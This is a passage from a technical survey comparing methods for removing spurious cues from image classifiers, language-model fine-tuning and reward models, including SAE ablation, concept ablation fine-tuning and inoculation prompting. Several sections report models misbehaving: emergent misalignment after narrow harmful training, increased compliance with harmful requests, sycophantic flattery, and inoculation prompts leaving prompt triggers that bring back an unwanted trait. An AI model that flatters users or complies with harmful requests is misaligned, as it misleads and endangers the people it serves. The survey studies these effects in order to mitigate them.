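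Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher, but only on Squares and with a weaker correlation between cue and label. The person's judgements improved the classifier, though the oracle's improved it more. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Adding images from the same kind of generator without any feedback raised accuracy by 12 points on Smiling and 4 on Squares, but had no effect on the other three datasets. The gains from CFKD therefore come mostly from the teacher's knowledge, which the oracle got from unbiased data.

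CFKD also needs a good method for editing the images. When Bender and colleagues replaced theirs with three older ones, none improved the classifier on Camelyon17.

Delzer and Bender tested DFR and group DRO under unfavourable conditions. DFR is meant to retrain the last layer on images the network hasn't seen, but they used a balanced subset of the training images because holding images back would have left less data for the original network. The subset had 32 images in most settings, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. DFR did well on Follicles, where the subset had 372 images and the network initially got 81.6% of them right.

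Group DRO normally trains a network from the start. Delzer and Bender instead used it to repair a finished network, so that every method would begin with the same one. That network had usually memorised its training images, including the rare ones, and they used a strong penalty on large parameters to counteract this. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to what group DRO can do. Yadav and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of about 92% on Waterbirds for both methods with more data and pretrained networks.

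Pretraining seems to matter a great deal. Bender and colleagues repeated the Camelyon17 test with UNI, a large network already trained on tissue images:

| Network | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| UNI, whole network fine-tuned | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| UNI, only a linear classifier trained | 70.6 | 73.6 | 75.2 |

CFKD's lead over DFR shrinks from 6.8 points to 2.3 and 1.6. Most projects would now start from a good pretrained network, so they might gain little from CFKD's extra work.

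Finally, Sidney Bender developed CFKD and co-wrote both papers, so nobody outside its own group has yet confirmed its lead. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that when rare groups have only a few examples, reweighting them achieves little, and new information about the cue, from edited images or an estimated direction, can achieve more. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD worked on Squares and Smiling even when the cue and the label always agreed, as they do in the set of male professors and female nurses.

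### Ablating SAE latents in CLIP

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate the cue's direction from labelled images. An SAE instead offers a ready-made set of directions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ablating some of these directions makes CLIP rely less on spurious cues.

Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on each of CLIP's 12 layers. They didn't have to train a classifier, because CLIP can classify images using only a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a landbird". On Waterbirds, the spurious cue was the background, as usual. On CelebA, they reversed the usual task and had CLIP identify gender, with blond hair as the cue.

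They chose latents by comparing images with and without the cue. A latent *j* went on the list if its average strength was higher on images with the cue by at least a threshold τ:

$$\bar f_j(\text{cue present}) > \bar f_j(\text{cue absent}) + \tau$$

They set every latent on the list to zero, one layer at a time. To choose τ, they tried values from one millionth to 1 on a validation set and applied two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for the best combination of overall and worst-group accuracy. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and let accuracy in other groups fall by up to 4%.

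The table gives worst-group accuracies on the test set, in per cent, for the best layer in each case:

| What they ablated | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 77.8 | 77.8 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Chosen latents | 81.1 | 86.7 | 24.6 | 36.6 |
| Random latents | 77.8 | 78.9 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| Chosen neurons | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |

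Overall accuracy rose slightly as well. On Waterbirds under the relaxed rule, for example, it went from 68.8% to 70.1%.

The strict gains are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images. If the group is that size, 81.1% means six more images classified correctly than before. The relaxed gains are about 16 images on CelebA and 91 of 642 on Waterbirds, which is harder to attribute to chance.

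Some of the improvement comes from picking the best result. Joseph and colleagues chose τ on validation data, but they picked the best layer and kind of SAE by test score. For CelebA, they tried 58 combinations of layer and SAE but only 12 layers of neurons. A fairer comparison uses one kind of SAE throughout. Under the relaxed rule, their standard SAEs beat the neurons in ten of the 12 layers, tied in one and lost in one, so the advantage over neurons seems real. Random latents are a weaker control, as they were for SHIFT, because only about 1% of latents are active at any one place in an image.

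The best layer was the seventh, eighth or ninth for blond hair and the second or fifth for backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse feature like a background is easier to isolate in early layers, before the network mixes it with other features. Delzer and Bender had a similar idea about simple cues, which held for P-ClArC on Squares but not consistently on CelebA Blond. Finding the best layer would require trying them all, with enough labelled validation images to choose between them.

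The best Waterbirds result, 36.6%, is far too low to be useful. In Wu and Cai's test, CLIP scored 45.3% on the worst group without repair, so the choice of CLIP model and captions may matter more than the ablation. Group DRO's scores of around 90% are not directly comparable, since they come from networks trained on thousands of labelled bird images.

Joseph and colleagues compared ablation with a trained defence on a related problem. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP tends to classify it as a tiger. Ablating 495 latents that responded to writing raised accuracy on three sets of such images from 66%, 63% and 54% to 72%, 67% and 79%. A simple existing defence, which learns an extra token to put before the class name in the caption, reached 73%, 66% and 83%. The two methods act on different halves of CLIP, and using both gave 73%, 67% and 88%. Ablation did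 about as well as the learned token on the first two sets and worse on the third, where the combination beat either method alone.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to report SAE ablation and group DRO in the same table, for images or for text. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes fairly close. It uses SAE latents to remove gender from CLIP's image representations. It considers this method alongside others made for CLIP, such as BendVLM, which adjusts the text prompts. This shows how feature removal compares with other adjustments to a trained model, but not with training on group labels.

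### Separating the cue during training

Another feature-level repair trains the network from the start to keep the cue separate from other features. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several versions of this idea with simple balancing. It doesn't include group DRO or SAEs, but the comparison is easier to interpret than the one with CFKD because balancing uses the same cue labels as the disentanglement methods.

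They used three datasets, and in each training set a spurious cue matched the label in 95% of the images. The first dataset has handwritten digits, and the cue is whether the strokes are thick or thin. The second has chest X-rays, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue is the patient's sex. The third has retinal scans, where the task is to find deposits called drusen and the cue is an artificial image distortion.

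The network summarised each image in four numbers. A linear classifier had to predict the label from the first two, z₁, and another had to predict the cue from the other two, z₂. Training then minimised

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,D(z_1, z_2)$$

where the first term is the average loss of the two classifiers and *D* measures how strongly the two pairs of numbers depend on each other. Müller and Berens tried three such measures: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy. They also tried an adversarial method, in which a second classifier tries to predict the cue from the same numbers as the label and the network learns to make it fail.

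The hardest test reversed the correlation, so that 95% of the test images had combinations that were rare in training. These are the AUC scores in per cent, where 50 is guessing:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retina scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Balancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Adversarial with balancing | 96 | 72 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
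| Distance correlation with balancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| Mutual information with balancing | 97 | 84 | 97 |
| Mean discrepancy | 91 | 49 | 82 |
| Mean discrepancy with balancing | 97 | 77 | 93 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with balancing. On the digits and the X-rays, the combination beat balancing alone by only one point. That lead may be real on the digits, where scores hardly varied between runs, but on the X-rays it is well within the variation. On the retina scans, the combination led by eight points. Balancing alone had a standard deviation of nine points over five runs there, so the lead is about twice its standard error. The combination's scores on those scans barely varied between runs.

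Without balancing, the distance correlation penalty barely helped on the X-rays. One likely reason is that the penalty conflicts with the task. If disease and sex go together in 95% of the training images, the pair of numbers that accurately predicts disease must depend on the pair that accurately predicts sex, and the penalty discourages this dependence. Balancing removes the correlation, so the penalty then targets only leakage of the cue. Mutual information did well without balancing, but training on the digits took 501 minutes, compared with three for distance correlation with balancing and one for balancing alone.

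The methods differed more in what the network represented than in how well it classified. On test data without the correlation, Müller and Berens tried to predict the cue from z₁, the part of the representation meant to encode the label. After balancing alone, their accuracy on the three datasets was 84%, 67% and 80%. Adding the distance correlation penalty lowered it to 52%, 54% and 55%, close to guessing. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that group DRO on CelebA produced a classifier that did well, although the layers below it still encoded gender.

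The strength of the correlation also affected how much a repair could help. On the digits, no method was much better than ordinary training until the cue matched the label in more than about 85% of the training images. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on the digits and 40 to 50 on the retina scans. On the X-rays, however, several methods, including plain balancing, already helped when the cue matched the label in 70% to 85% of the training images.

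## Does removing features help when a language model is fine-tuned?

SHIFT retrained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model. People often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it instead, which means training the model's own weights further on examples of the answers they want. The problem of the ambiguous set can also occur in fine-tuning. If every answer in the training data is both correct and flattering, the model may learn to flatter.

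### Projecting out a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the model's activations while the model trains. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how its activations differ from the original model's.
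2. Find directions that account for the difference, using either principal components or SAE latents.
3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that most activate each direction and pick out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again while projecting those directions out of its activations.
5. Use the finished model without the projection.

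The projection replaces each activation *h* with

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

where the columns of *Q* are the chosen directions, at right angles to each other and of length one. It also applies when training works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, so the model gets no signal to use those directions.

Ablating a concept during training has a different effect from ablating it afterwards. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a cue and some evidence about the job. In the training data, the cue is 2 for nurses and −2 for professors, and the evidence is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors. A linear classifier that starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent always gives the cue twice as much weight as the evidence. If training stops when a nurse scores 5, the weights are 2 and 1. A male nurse with a cue of −2 and evidence of 1 then scores −4 + 1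 = −3, so the classifier labels him a professor. Ablating the cue afterwards raises his score to 1, which corrects the label, but the ablation has to stay in place for as long as the classifier is in use.

If the cue is ablated during training instead, the classifier always receives zero for it, so its weight stays at zero. The evidence has to produce the score of 5 alone, so its weight becomes 5. When the projection is removed, the cue returns to the activations but has no effect, and the male nurse scores 5.

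This is useful for a language model, which may need the concept for other purposes. A model that could no longer represent gender would write poorly about people. But the projection gives less protection in a language model than in this example, because fine-tuning also changes the layers that SHIFT kept fixed. Those layers could learn to represent the cue in a new direction.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

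Inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in October 2025, adds to the training prompts an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The training answers stay the same, and the finished model runs without the instruction. The method does not edit the network's activations and, unlike counterfactual augmentation, does not add examples that break the correlation.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on a spurious cue in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt listed the topics the review mentioned. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. One inoculation prompt was "Reviews with the ambiance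 category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

The best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, averaged over at least ten training runs. Even the worst did substantially better than the main baseline, which trains normally and adds a corrective instruction only at test time. Prompts that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the gain doesn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. Inoculation also beat every baseline in a second version of the experiment, where food was the cue and the prompts didn't list the topics. None of the baselines ablated features or deleted the passages about ambiance.

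Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. The instruction somewhat reduced how strongly GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals, but it did not have this effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

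Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less need to change the model. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a compatible account of why unwanted traits get learned. It treats a trait *S* as spurious for a task *T* if the two were independent in the text the model originally learned from, and splits the fine-tuning loss into two parts:

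$$L \approx \mathbb{E}[-\log p(T)] + \mathbb{E}[-\log p(S \mid T)]$$

When the model assigns the trait a low probability on the task, the second part is large and causes large changes to the weights. An instruction that specifies the trait should shrink this part.

Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for how much of the trait remains:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

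The left-hand side is the change in how often the model shows the trait without the instruction. T_data is how often the training answers show it, T_prompted is how often the untrained model shows it when given the instruction, and *k* is the share of the learning that carries over once the instruction is gone. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering before training and 90% of the training answers are. Ordinary training would raise the model's rate to about 90%. If the instruction alone gets the untrained model to 80%, only 10 points are left to learn. With *k* = 0.9, training adds 9 points, so the finished model flatters 19% of the time.

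The formula also implies that if the instruction brings out the wanted trait as well, the model won't learn that trait either. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief and inoculated against brevity, it kept most of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful and they inoculated against playfulness, the model failed to learn empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Erasing a gender direction that overlaps with profession causes similar damage.

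Finding a good instruction takes some trial and error. On the restaurant reviews, prompts that made the untrained model rely more on ambiance also tended to work better in training, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.57 in a test on flattery, where a small model learned from conversations in which the user's solution to a maths problem was always correct. In that test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

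Inoculation doesn't fully remove the cue or trait. When the test prompt included an instruction to use ambiance, the inoculated restaurant model relied on it more than an ordinarily trained model did. Tan and colleagues likewise found that some prompts still brought out the behaviour they had inoculated against.

### A direct comparison

Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with inoculation prompting in nine set-ups where the training data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. Four of the set-ups involved emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, and wanted it to learn French without becoming harmful in general.

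They also tested three other methods. Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training, which works much like an inoculation prompt. Another baseline penalises the model for changing its answers on neutral text. Their own method trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the unwanted trait, then attaches it during fine-tuning and discards it afterwards.

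On average over the nine set-ups, the adapters offered the best trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one, followed by inoculation prompting and preventative steering. CAFT was not among the better methods. In three set-ups, no prompt could reliably bring out the unwanted trait, such as hate speech that the model refuses to write. The adapters worked in all three, but inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods there, and CAFT was slightly better than it.

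This is fairly weak evidence against CAFT, because the confidence intervals are wide and results varied a lot between set-ups. In the misalignment set-ups, Riché and colleagues also used the best of three prompts for inoculation prompting and preventative steering, but tried only one version of CAFT. That version used the top five principal components at each of three layers, with a language model as judge, and took them from the effect of the adapter rather than from a model fine-tuned on the task. Because it used only principal components, the comparison can't show whether SAE latents would have done better.

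In three of the set-ups, inoculation prompting also allowed prompts similar to the inoculation prompt to trigger the unwanted trait, even when those prompts included an instruction *not* to show it. The simplest version of the adapters did not create such triggers in these tests.

### SAE latents against probes in preference training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that earlier work on CAFT and similar methods mostly used small, narrow datasets with deliberately planted correlations. They instead used Dolci, a large public dataset for training chatbots that contains pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training on these pairs made Llama-3.1-8B overuse bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes.

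They tried to stop the model from learning one of these habits at a time. To detect a habit, they used SAE latents, the difference between average activations, or trained detectors such as linear probes. They then used the detector to remove training examples, remove individual tokens, steer the activations, or correct the reward that training maximises:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

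Here *s* is the detector's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. With a suitable λ, the model gains nothing merely because an answer contains emoji.

Removing tokens and correcting the reward worked best overall, usually with little loss of general ability, although the results depended heavily on the detector. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one habit, using SAE latents changed the others less than most alternatives did. Linear probes often detected formatting in general. But SAE latents also reduced formatting less overall, perhaps because the SAE had split a habit such as bold text into several latents for different contexts. The SAE might therefore be a better choice for removing only emoji, and a probe for making answers plainer in general.

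Bhalla and colleagues measured these habits with a string search. Using the same search to choose which tokens to remove would be a natural baseline, much like deleting gendered words from biographies.

The results were mixed on less superficial behaviour. Training on Dolci made models comply with more harmful requests. Correcting the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. None of the methods significantly reduced flattery in answers about physics. On broader tests of flattery, the model already scored high before training on the preference data, and a stronger correction only returned it to about that level. These methods change what the model learns from the new data, so they have little effect on behaviour it already had.

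### Removing cues from reward models

Any cue that a reward model relies on can spread to the chatbot it helps to train. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a preference for Markdown formatting from six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one plain, and looked for SAE latents that were consistently stronger on the formatted answers. They set the top ten latents to zero and replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This discards the error term, which SHIFT keeps.

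The test asks the reward model to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. In the easy part, the correct answer has the better formatting. In the hard part the incorrect one does, and in the normal part the formatting is the same. These are mean accuracies over the six models, in per cent:

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
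| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |
| Zeroing SAE latents | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |

Zeroing the latents narrowed the accuracy gap between the easy and hard parts from about 42 points to 30, so most of the reliance on formatting remained. Accuracy in the normal part fell by about one point. For a reward model based on Gemma, accuracy in the hard part rose from 39.1% to 44.8%.

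Sun and colleagues' conclusion that debiasing requires an SAE rests on a comparison with a weak baseline, which ruined the reward models. The baseline subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations from every answer, including plain answers that have no formatting to remove. If the reward were a linear function of those activations, this would lower both rewards equally and never change which answer wins. In a real network it can overcorrect badly. One model went from 88.9% to 20.8% on the easy part and from 47.3% to 81.5% on the hard part, so it favoured plain text more strongly than it had favoured formatting. Projecting out the direction, as P-ClArC does for images, would remove only as much formatting as each answer contains. Stripping the Markdown with a script before scoring would be even simpler.

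The cues that matter can also differ between datasets. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models tended to penalise longer answers to maths problems, although the usual concern is that reward models favour long answers. The paper's reward model, trained to ignore such cues, gave nearly the same average reward at every length.

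Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, therefore choose which cues to correct for each new dataset, based on how strongly each one affects the rewards there. They edit only the last layer, which multiplies the activation by weights *w*. First they train an encoder like an SAE's, but with one latent reserved for each known cue and with labels, such as word counts, to make the latent track that cue. They then find the direction *C* along which activations vary with the latent and remove some of it from the weights:

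$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

With λ = 1, this has the same effect as projecting *C* out of every activation.

Liu and colleagues compared this with two kinds of retraining. One follows RRM, a published method for making reward models more robust. The other fine-tunes on pairs of answers that differ in a chosen cue. These are mean accuracies over five reward models, in per cent:

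| Test | No repair | RRM | Fine-tuning on edited pairs | BiasReducer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard part of the formatting test | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 60.8 |
| Human preferences that conflict with style | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 50.8 |
| Collection of judging biases | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.9 |

BiasReducer had the best average on all three, although RRM beat it on the third test for two of the five reward models.

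The SAE seems to contribute little to this result. When Liu and colleagues corrected one cue at a time using the latent's own decoder direction in place of *C*, the gains on the three tests fell from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to about half a point each. The latents of an ordinary SAE, matched to cues only after training, correlated less with the cues (0.26, against 0.55) and led to smaller gains. The successful version relies on labels and on a covariance direction like the one in LEACE. Calculating that direction from the word counts, without an autoencoder, would provide a good baseline for the length cue.

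The repair carried over to chatbots trained with the edited reward model. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before this training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.24 out of 10 before training, 4.29 with the original reward model and 4.53 with the edited one. For a second chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B, the edited reward model reduced flattery and wordiness, but quality was the same with either reward model.

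## What must each method be told, and when can it not run?

BiasReducer needed labels for every cue it corrected. SHIFT needed no cue labels, but it required an SAE and a person to read the latents. Requirements like these often determine which method someone can use, regardless of accuracy.

The table lists what each method needs in its usual form. A counterexample here means an example in which the cue and the label disagree, such as a biography of a male nurse. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) and Park and colleagues both sort methods by the group labels they need, and the entries on group labels mostly follow them. The other entries follow from how each method works.

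| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for choosing settings | Name for the cue | Counterexamples | SAE | Person's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| JTT | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DFR | For a small balanced set | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| P-ClArC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
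| LEACE | Cue labels only | No | Yes | Yes, perhaps from other data | No | No |
| SAE ablation as in SCR | Cue labels only | No | Yes | Yes, perhaps from other data | Yes | No |
| Word deletion | No | No | Yes | No | No | Choosing words |
| Counterfactual edits | No | No | Usually | No | No | Making or checking edits |
| Inoculation prompting | No | No | Yes | No | No | Writing the instruction |
| Concept bottleneck probing | No | No | No | No | No | Listing relevant concepts |
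| CFKD | No | No | No | No | No | Judging edited images |
| SHIFT | No | No | No | No | Yes | Judging latents |

Every method that runs without counterexamples depends on the judgement of a person, or of a model used in place of one. Removing features doesn't by itself avoid labelling, since P-ClArC and the ablation in SCR both need labels for the cue.

### When the cue and the label always agree

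On the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses, imagine one classifier that uses only profession, f_P, and another that uses only gender, f_G. Suppose both give the correct label the same high probability on every training example. Then for any weights w_i,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_P(x_i), y_i) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_G(x_i), y_i)$$

Ordinary training weights all examples equally, balancing weights them by group size, group DRO by group loss, and JTT by an earlier model's mistakes. None of these weightings can favour the profession classifier over the gender classifier. Held-out data from the same source can't either, because the two classifiers agree there too. In practice the two classifiers' losses will differ slightly, but the difference reflects which rule is easier to learn, which may well be the gender rule.

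Two of the four groups are empty, so group DRO has no male nurses or female professors to upweight and can only shift weight between the two professions. JTT's error set may contain some female nurses and male professors that the first model misclassified, but repeating them leaves the correlation at 100%. DFR has no balanced set to train on. P-ClArC can't compare examples with different cue values within a class, because every example in a class has the same value.

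Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this situation by deleting both rare groups from the Waterbirds training set. These are the test accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Average | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary training | 60.5 | 7.0 |
| JTT | 44.6 | 26.5 |
| Group DRO | 55.6 | 47.1 |
| DivDis | 87.6 | 82.4 |

Group DRO's average of 55.6% was close to guessing, so its 47.1% is weak evidence of a partial repair. On a similar version of MultiNLI, group DRO and JTT both reached about 40% on the worst group, compared with 22.8% for ordinary training and 33.3% for guessing. Such gains are consistent with the argument above. Nothing in the data steers the network towards the right rule, but weights and stopping times can still affect which of several equally good rules it finds.

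Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, gets its extra information from unlabelled photographs that include all four groups. It trains two classifiers on top of one shared network. Both must fit the training labels, but a penalty makes their predictions on the unlabelled photographs less dependent on each other. One classifier tends to rely on the bird and the other on the background. A person then labels the 16 photographs on which the two classifiers disagree most, and the method keeps the classifier that gets more of them right.

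DivDis may not need sixteen labels, since with four it beat DFR with 128. On a simpler dataset, where each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, one label was enough. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing a classifier without new labels, by looking at heat maps of the image regions each one uses. In all these cases, DivDis still needs unlabelled counterexamples, which the ambiguous set doesn't contain.

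### How a person supplies the missing information

Word deletion, counterfactual edits and feature ablation can run on the ambiguous set because each makes the gender rule fit worse or harder to learn. Deleting "she" and "he" prevents a classifier from getting every label right from the pronouns. Adding a counterfactual biography of a male nurse raises the gender rule's loss because the rule mislabels it. SHIFT leaves the text unchanged but removes most of the gender information from the classifier's input activations.

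In each case, a person has decided that gender is irrelevant. Someone who writes an inoculation prompt makes the same kind of decision. For CFKD, the judgement came from an oracle trained on unbiased data.

The ambiguous set can't be used to detect mistakes by the person who interprets SHIFT's latents. If that person ablated the latents for nursing and kept the ones for women, the classifier could still label every ambiguous biography correctly. Checking the repair requires at least a few labelled counterexamples. Marks and colleagues had the balanced set for this, but someone with only ambiguous data would have to trust the interpreter's judgement.

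### Did SHIFT have counterexamples after all?

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT needs no "disambiguating labeled data", meaning labelled examples where the intended signal predicts the label better than the cue does. They acknowledge that they used additional unlabelled text to interpret the latents. They also used the balanced set to choose a layer in their Gemma experiment.

In a 2024 online discussion, a reader questioned how much the unlabelled text contributed to SHIFT. The SAEs and their interpretations came from a large general collection of text, which presumably includes male nurses and female professors. The reader argued that SHIFT is therefore closer to solving the easier problem that DivDis addresses, where unlabelled counterexamples are available.

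One of SHIFT's developers replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough to interpret the latents. If a latent responds only to female pronouns, a person can see this in biographies of female nurses. Strictly, the person can't rule out from those biographies that the latent responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but the developer thought this would be "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". The developer conceded that such alternatives might be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour, but saw no fundamental reason counterexamples would be necessary.

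The reply is convincing for pronouns. "She" and "RN" are different words, so a person can tell their latents apart even if every biography contains both. The reply is less convincing for cues that spread over a whole text. If all the nurses' biographies came from one website with its own house style, a latent active throughout them could represent either the style or the subject, and a person would need text from elsewhere to tell which.

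The reply also covers only the interpretation of the latents, although the reader had asked about the SAE's training as well. An SAE trained only on the ambiguous biographies might not separate gender from profession so cleanly, and training one would test this directly. The language model also learned from general text, but this helps every method that uses the model, including concept bottleneck probing. SHIFT does avoid labelled counterexamples, as its developers say, but the SAE, the language model and the person all bring in information from outside the ambiguous biographies, including the fact that some nurses are men.

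### When there are only a few counterexamples

Group methods can run once every group has some examples, but they may not run well. Park and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, with the colour as the cue. A quarter of the labels were wrong at random, so about 75% was the best possible score. These are worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

| How often colour matches the label | Images in the smallest group | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
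| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 3,002 | 30.9 | 73.1 |
| 95% | 731 | 10.1 | 70.7 |
| 99% | 138 | 8.5 | 38.7 |
| One group missing | 0 | 9.7 | 44.1 |

Group DRO did well with 731 images in the smallest group and badly with 138. In the last row, the training set still had 3,000 counterexamples of the other kind, but these didn't make up for the missing group. Group DRO's average accuracy in the last two rows was 50.3% and 53.6%, again close to guessing.

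When a dataset has several spurious cues, some groups may have no images even if the dataset is fairly large. In Alavi's test with cats and dogs, each of four cues matched the label 95% of the time. If the cues are independent, all four fail to match in about six images per million, so the 8,000 training images probably included none. Training on edited images, which could supply the missing combinations, reached 71.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 43.6% for DFR, 34.4% for group DRO and 0.2% for JTT.

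Even many counterexamples can't show which feature is the spurious cue. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with digits pooled from two equally large sources. Overall, the digits' shape matches the label 75% of the time and their colour matches it 85% of the time. These pooled figures fit two cases. If shape is the real feature, colour could match the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. If colour is the real feature, shape could match the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

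Both stories produce the same pooled data. Shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of images, only colour matches in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm given only the images and labels therefore can't determine which story is true. Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is quite general.

They then built both datasets and tested three methods on images in which the spurious feature usually pointed to the wrong label. EIIL is similar to JTT in that it uses a biased first model to guess the groups. IRM knows which source each image came from and looks for a classifier that works equally well in both. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

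| Method | Shape is the real feature | Colour is the real feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, without source labels | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, with source labels | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL assumes that whatever feature the first model relies on is spurious. When the first model relied on the real feature, EIIL ruined a working classifier. Lin and colleagues point out that JTT depends on the same assumption.

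### How much do validation labels matter?

JTT isn't the only method that does badly when nobody has group labels for choosing its settings. Liu and colleagues found the same for two similar methods. Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong, and CVaR DRO trains on whichever share of the examples currently has the highest loss. Lee and colleagues later ran the same test on DivDis. These are worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, with settings chosen by either worst-group or average accuracy on validation data:

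| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| DivDis | 85.6 | 81.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

The first three methods lost between 14 and 53 points, which eliminated JTT's advantage over ordinary training. DivDis lost much less, though its CelebA score was poor either way. *Just Mix Once* (2022) reports a smaller loss for its method on bird images. Without group labels, that method came within about 5% of JTT with validation labels, but the paper describes this result as preliminary.

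Published comparisons can hide this dependence. Park and colleagues chose the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, even for methods that train without them. This applies the same standard to every method, but someone without group labels shouldn't expect the same scores. When group labels are missing, *Change is Hard* (2023) uses worst-class accuracy instead, which needs only class labels. That measure will miss a failing group if the group is a small part of its class.

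Inferred cue labels aren't always a good substitute for true ones. On the ovarian follicle images, Delzer and Bender found only a fragile link between validation and test accuracy even with true cue labels. When the labels came from clustering relevance maps, choosing settings by validation accuracy was about as good as choosing them at random.

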